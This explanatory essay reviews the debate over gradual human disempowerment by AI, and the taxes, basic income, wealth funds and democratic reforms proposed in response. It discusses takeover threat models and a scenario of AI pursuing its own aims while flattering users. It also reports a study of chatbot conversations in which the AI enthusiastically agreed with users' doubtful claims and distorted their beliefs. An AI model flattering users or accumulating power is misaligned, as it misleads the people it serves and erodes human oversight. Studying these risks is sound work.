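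Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer meet even their basic needs. A family can't afford food or heating because AI-run businesses outbid it for land and energy. Businesses no longer sell some necessities because people have too little money to make supplying them profitable. Entertainment, however, is nearly free. The family can't understand the laws it lives under, and the government treats it as a nuisance to be managed.

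The relative form requires fewer assumptions and better fits the evidence from oil states, where living standards often rose while democracy suffered. It would also be harder to notice, because growth and public services would look excellent.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. A few dozen people lead the American and Chinese governments and the top AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control, and so few people should be able to agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

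Davidson gave that figure in rough notes he made after a couple of days with the paper, and others expect something very different. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if AI is aligned with its users and developers.

Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control states and large companies. He says the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over them. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up the rest of their power with those examples in mind. The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that went with it, but it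 is poor evidence that rulers lose power without resisting.

Davidson also tried to construct the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AI that doesn't seek power but mostly pursues worthless aims of its own. People who hand more control to AI get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells the truth about where this is leading. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop, but none is desperate to do so because none expects to die. Eventually more than 99% of what the AI produces goes to its own aims. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because he expects fewer people to hold power, which would make agreement easier.

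The answer would make little difference to most people, who would have no leverage in either case. Davidson accepts that, even if no one planned it, competition and cultural change could disempower nearly everyone except those who own capital and control AI.

### Whom would an aligned AI serve?

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. If AI were wiser and had people's interests at heart, keeping humans in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

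Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI would be aligned with. If the US government's AI systems served the government as an institution, officials would end up approving decisions they had no real power to change. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens would fight this. He accepts Davidson's conclusion if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but rejects it if the word is used in the more common sense that AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves.

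Davidson asked in response why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. It might, and this seems the most promising answer to Kulveit's dilemma. But constitutions are vague, and somebody would have to decide what the official purposes required in each case. People would be relying on the judgement of either the AI or officials who no longer needed the public for much.

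### Could people fix the problems as they appear?

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would leave time to respond, which a coup or an AI takeover might not, so it may be better to wait until people understand the problem and have more capable AI to help. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, since millions of AI researchers could work on the flaws at more than 100 times human speed.

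*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that losing influence would also weaken people's ability to reverse the loss. Voters, regulators and journalists would have to notice the problem and act on it while they were losing influence themselves.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to show how this could become irreversible. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden dangers. Sahoo expects AI-run media to make it worse by amplifying whatever causes outrage. Institutions then move staff and money from prevention to emergencies and delegate more decisions to AI. As they lose their experts, they lose the ability to challenge what the AI recommends, and the AI goes on applying values that people have since outgrown. With the paper's main parameter values, the central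 equation is

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

where C is the human capacity to challenge AI decisions, D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 if it doesn't. With everything delegated and the capacity unused, C falls by 17% a year. Sahoo reports that it passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions.

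The model's conclusion is built into its equation, in which delegation and disuse can only reduce capacity, C, and nothing can increase it. Capacity therefore can never recover, whatever the parameter values. Sahoo nevertheless reports that the most ambitious reforms lead to recovery, which this equation cannot produce.

The supporting evidence has problems too. Sahoo writes that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of federal spending. Those percentages imply a total federal budget of about $175 billion, but the actual budget in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion. To support the claim that unused skills decay, Sahoo cites a paper whose title begins "No temporal decay". People may well lose skills they hand over to AI, which would be a good reason not to wait too long, but Sahoo's paper gives no reliable estimate of the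 time available.

### Coups, propaganda and resistance

A critic of Drago and Laine's essays argued that the essays put too much weight on slow economic effects. The critic thought that if people lost control without misaligned AI, the cause would more likely be an AI-enabled coup, propaganda or lobbying, and that these might need different remedies. Laine answered that coups and lobbying become much easier once people have no economic role. He agreed that economic pressure often acts slowly but thought that fast AI progress and crises could speed it up. The critic replied that fast progress and crises would speed up coups and propaganda just as much.

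A coup is easier if there are no soldiers to refuse orders and no workers to strike, so the loss of economic leverage adds to the danger even if something else directly causes the takeover. But a small group with enough AI-controlled weapons could seize power while most people still had jobs, and protecting people's economic role would do little to prevent that.

People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance that usually accompanies disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He also expects the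 European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, so he thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of powerful AI alone provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops.

The criticism has merit. Kulveit and colleagues mention protest mainly to explain how AI surveillance could defeat it, and they say little about what angry voters might achieve before then. But Jedlička's examples also show the limits of resistance. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts, and full automation would remove that kind of leverage. Resistance therefore looks most promising early on. Jedlička says that his framework is not a complete predictive model, and that events could follow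 the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

### Evidence from chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how AI use might already be disempowering people, concerns private life. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for three risks: that the chatbot would distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

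Severe risks were rare. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically the user made a doubtful claim, such as that they were the target of a conspiracy, and the chatbot enthusiastically agreed. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

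Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because many people would never return to the chat to report their regret.

The study by Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and did not measure economic leverage. It counts people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values, however few options they have. By that standard, a prisoner can be empowered, and so can someone with no job, savings or influence over the government. Sharma and colleagues describe the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured.

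The study is more relevant to the argument about culture. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. The share of risky conversations in that set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed. If people generally prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, companies have a commercial reason to supply one, much as in Davidson's scenario.

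## Basic income, shared ownership and other proposed responses

Governments could respond to the loss of wages by paying people, giving them a share in the companies that replaced them, keeping them useful for longer, or strengthening their political voice. An income might let people live comfortably, but it would give them leverage only if people in power would lose something by ignoring them. The table shows what each proposal offers and the conditions under which it would last once the state no longer needed its citizens.

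| Proposal | What people would get | What it would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Income | The government continues to pay |
| Taxes on AI | Nothing directly, since the money goes to the government | The government can collect the tax and chooses to spend it on people |
| Public wealth fund | Income and indirect ownership | Politicians leave the fund and its payments alone |
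| Personal shares in AI companies | Income and direct ownership | Courts protect small owners, and people keep their shares |
| AI tools that assist workers | Usefulness | People still add something that AI can't |
| Democratic reform | Political voice | Officials obey voters and courts |

### Universal basic income

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Paying each of the roughly 340 million residents of the United States $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. That is about 13% of GDP and almost 80% of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025. The net cost would be lower, because UBI could replace some existing benefits and the government could tax part of it back from people who don't need it.

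From 2020 to 2023, OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped fund, ran one of the largest American cash trials, with 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. It gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 got $50 a month. People who received the larger sum spent more on food, rent and transport, and worked a little over an hour less a week than the comparison group. Their mental health improved, but the improvement faded after the first year.

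Basic income trials measure what people do with money but can't measure bargaining power, because the recipients can still work and live in a society where the government needs nearly everyone else to work too.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would fund a generous UBI. Budgets are already tight, and US Social Security reserves are projected to run out in about 2033. Growth fast enough to pay for UBI may arrive only with general-purpose robots, so office workers could lose their jobs years before governments can fund it. Competition between states would also discourage generous payments. States would find it hard to extend payments to non-citizens, so people in countries that earn little from AI could get nothing.

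Tight budgets are a weaker objection than they seem, at least for rich countries, since Italy already spends a larger share of its GDP on public pensions than this UBI would cost the United States. The gap before robots arrive is more worrying, because tax revenue from wages would be falling just as more people needed help. The exclusion of non-citizens seems the hardest problem to solve. A Bangladeshi garment worker who loses her job to an American company's robots has no vote in the United States, and her own government may have no AI industry to tax.

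### Dependence on the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if taxes on AI raised plenty of money for UBI, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the state would take over from the economy in supporting people. Such a government could threaten to stop paying its critics, or let inflation erode everyone's payments.

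Paying everyone the same amount would make it harder for a government to punish its opponents, because it would have to break an obvious rule to do so. Drago and Laine also suggest constitutional requirements that governments meet people's basic needs. Voters could demand these protections while they can still strike and withhold taxes. Once the protections were law, a later government would have to repeal them openly.

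Alaska's experience suggests that a guarantee of UBI would need to protect the payment itself as well as the fund behind it. The state has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but its constitution protects the fund's capital and not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut the following year. Residents lost about $1,000 each, even though they could vote and most of them had jobs. A guaranteed payment would still rely on judges to enforce the guarantee and officials to obey them.

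### Taxes on AI

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. Their technical paper gives a formula for the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote it as

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of national income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when taxes rise. Suppose ε is 0.5. If capital gets 40% of income, the maximum is about 46% of GDP. If capital gets 90%, the maximum falls below 10%, however high the government sets the rate.

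What should replace these taxes depends, in Korinek and Lockwood's view, on who is using the economy's output. In a first stage, AI displaces workers but people still do most of the consuming. Governments should then tax consumption, including AI services that people buy for themselves. They should avoid taxing robots and computing power, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They also favour taxing "rents", meaning returns above what it takes to get someone to invest, such as monopoly profits or the value of unimproved land. (Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

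In a second stage, AI systems might run companies themselves and reinvest almost everything in data centres and power stations. There would be little consumption or profit to tax, so governments might have to tax the AI systems' accumulation of resources directly. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) treats this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value having things sooner. The analysis assumes a government that can tax the systems running most of the economy and wants to spend the money on people, but the main dispute is over whether such a government would exist.

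Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a more specific tax for the first stage. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The token tax would add a percentage to the bill, so a 10% tax on $1 of use would raise 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would get the money, including countries with no AI companies of their own. To stop companies under-reporting, the cloud provider that runs the model would check the bill in up to three ways:

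1. It compares the company's token count with its own records.
2. If it can't verify the count, it charges for the average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil.
3. If that fails too, the company has to show outside auditors how its model generated the text.

Irwin, Wu and Barez say nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two checks, so a tax introduced now would need the third and most intrusive one. A company could also avoid the cloud provider by running an open model on its own computers. They suggest a registry of advanced chips as a first step toward detecting this.

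A larger gap in the proposal is that, following Korinek and Lockwood, it exempts AI that businesses use to produce other things. A company that replaced all its accountants with AI would pay no token tax, while someone asking a chatbot for a recipe would. A broad consumption tax such as VAT avoids this problem by taxing the company's final products, but the United States has no federal VAT.

Irwin, Wu and Barez also prefer their tax to a tax on computing because it would raise the same amount if a more efficient model produced the same text with half the computing. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but their tax is a percentage, so revenue would fall whenever efficiency gains reduced the price.

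American politicians and executives have proposed several taxes on AI in 2026. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists a federal charge per token proposed by the investor Mark Cuban, and a token tax proposed by the Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow to pay for a workforce fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for a tax on data centres' energy use. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on token bills, reserved for displaced workers, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei floated a 3% levy on revenue from model use. The writer Dave Friedman objected that token prices have been falling about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge like Cuban's would soon be either crushing or trivial. He also warned that taxing domestic providers would favour foreign ones.

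These proposals would all raise money, but none would oblige a government to keep spending it on people. Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early would help get the taxes passed, but a later government could keep them and cut the spending.

### Countries that import AI

Most of these proposals come from the United States, where the leading AI companies pay at least some tax. Wossnig simulated a country like Britain that buys most of its AI from abroad. The model contains households, companies, a government and a foreign owner who supplies the AI and collects a licence fee worth about an eighth of the country's output. Taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing largely miss that fee, but it can be reached by taxing AI revenue earned in the country or the fee itself as it crosses the border. Without such a tax, the foreign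 owner keeps reinvesting and ends up with about 70% of the country's capital, or almost all of it if the fee grows as AI does more of the work.

A token tax that exempted businesses would also miss most of this money, because in the model, companies pay the licence fee.

Wossnig finds that the main problem for a country that owns its AI is inequality at home. In the model, taxes on wealth cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. UBI funded by income tax leaves the coefficient almost unchanged, because people spend the money and the same owners keep the capital. If the government promises UBI without enough tax to pay for it, government debt grows out of control.

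These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the economy always runs at full capacity, so lost wages can't cause a slump. Wealthy people shelter some of their money from the wealth tax, but only 2% of household shareholdings move abroad for each percentage point of tax. No real country has wealth as evenly spread as a Gini of 0.15 implies, which suggests that the model overstates how well wealth taxes work. The model also leaves out politics, so the government always taxes and pays the amounts set in the simulation. The finding about licence fees seems the most useful, because it follows mainly from who owns the AI and where they live.

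### Public funds and personal shares

A public wealth fund would buy shares in AI companies and pay some of the returns to citizens. Korinek and Lockwood like this because the payments would automatically rise or fall with AI's economic impact. They also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share their gains if they make a transformative breakthrough. Drago and Laine suggest a fund that owns part of highly automated companies and must pay citizens a fixed percentage.

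A fund could give people some leverage, because it could vote its shares and replace a company's directors. But whoever ran the fund would hold that power. If the government ran it, people would depend on the state much as they would under UBI.

Personal shares would avoid this, since a government would have to take them from millions of legal owners. But people might sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many poor people sold theirs cheaply. Oligarchs soon controlled much of the economy. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people could not then use their shares to raise money in an emergency.

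### Would capital protect its owners?

Drago and Laine expect capital to matter more after AGI. Talent is currently difficult to buy, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. AI would remove all three obstacles, so anyone with enough money could buy as much talent as they wanted. Those who were rich when AGI arrived could then keep their advantage permanently. Drago and Laine don't expect politics to correct this. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate policy.

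In a 2025 essay summarised by Kulveit and colleagues, Beren Millidge says he thinks owning capital won't be enough to keep power when technology is changing quickly. The English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, who owned the businesses that were growing. People who own ordinary shares or houses when AGI arrives might fall behind in the same way.

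The aristocracy's decline is an example of relative disempowerment, because its members lost influence but stayed comfortable. Many remained rich for generations, and the Grosvenor family, which owned the land under Mayfair, is still among the richest in Britain.

Retirees are the most hopeful comparison. They produce little and live on pensions and savings, yet nobody takes their property, partly because everyone else relies on the same property laws. This might still protect people after AGI, because companies and investors would also want secure ownership, and a government that seized pensioners' shares would alarm them. But today's retirees are also protected because they vote in large numbers and younger workers expect to retire one day. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2018 warning by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to preserve their property rights. A government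 could also tax small owners heavily without formally changing their property rights.

Even if capital protects its owners, most people have very little of it. The poorer half of American households own less than 3% of the country's wealth, so they would need to be given capital before it could protect them.

### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine propose to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI and democratize institutions. They put catastrophes first because they expect a serious attack or accident to make governments centralise control of AI, leaving everyone else with none. They propose building defences instead, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software, through government programmes modelled on the American push for Covid vaccines. This approach is risky if attackers improve faster than the defences.

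Diffusion is the part that deals most directly with leverage. In the short term, Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. People and small businesses could train cheap, open models on their own knowledge and keep control of their data. Each extra year that companies needed workers would give those workers time to build savings and a stake in the AI economy, and give voters time to react. Drago and Laine accept that this need won't last forever and that the tools might mainly help the most talented, though they think states would keep investing in everyone to find those few.

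In April 2025 they thought the world had at least a few years. They wrote that, on the trend at the time, AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. The figures came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and mostly uses software tasks that a computer can grade.

Progress has been much faster. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its results in May 2026, could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% reliability. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says METR's November update found that the best models could do tasks of about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. It doesn't give the reliability level, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the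 trends at 50% and 80% as very similar. Getting from 3 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes almost six doublings, or 21 months at that rate, so AI would reach the milestone in early 2028, about four years sooner than Drago and Laine estimated.

They also expected AI to take longer to master vague tasks that need context and are hard to judge, and this prediction has held up better. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR cautions that even an AI able to do day-long tasks could not automate all jobs, because most work is messier than METR's tests and depends on knowing the workplace. People may therefore stay useful for longer than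 the 2028 date suggests, but mainly in work that requires judgement. A programme that relies on retraining and new tools has much less time to help people in other kinds of work.

For the long term, Drago and Laine propose AI agents that each learn one person's knowledge, taste and judgement and use them to earn money for that person. The state would tax this income, so it would still have an incentive to help its citizens prosper. This is the most ambitious proposal for restoring leverage itself, but it works only if the user adds something that customers will pay for. If AI had better judgement than the user, the agent would be worth no more than any other copy of the same model. Its earnings would then depend on how much computing the user could afford, and the rich could afford far more.

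Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as directors or senior executives. The ban would be easy to introduce now, before any company relies on such arrangements, and would make it harder for AI systems to accumulate wealth of their own. But a human director could still approve whatever the AI recommended, and the ban would not stop a few people from owning almost everything.

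### Protecting political voice

The democratic part of Drago and Laine's programme includes campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. They worry that a president or prime minister with AI could act too quickly for judges and lawmakers to keep up. They also want AI that tracks which companies lobbied for a bill, and "digital advocates" that can tell officials in detail what people want. These advocates would help a government that wanted to listen to people, but wouldn't give an indifferent government a reason to start listening.

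Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response. The first is to measure the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The second is to limit AI's influence through human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and restrictions on AI ownership. The third is to strengthen people's influence with faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue on their behalf. The fourth is basic research into how a society of people and AI systems could continue to serve people.

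The two programmes share several policies, but Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about making limits last. The more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that adopt strict limits could also fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits mainly as stopgaps that need international agreement. Measurement would be the easiest policy to start, and could warn voters while they still have leverage. But Kulveit and colleagues say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.
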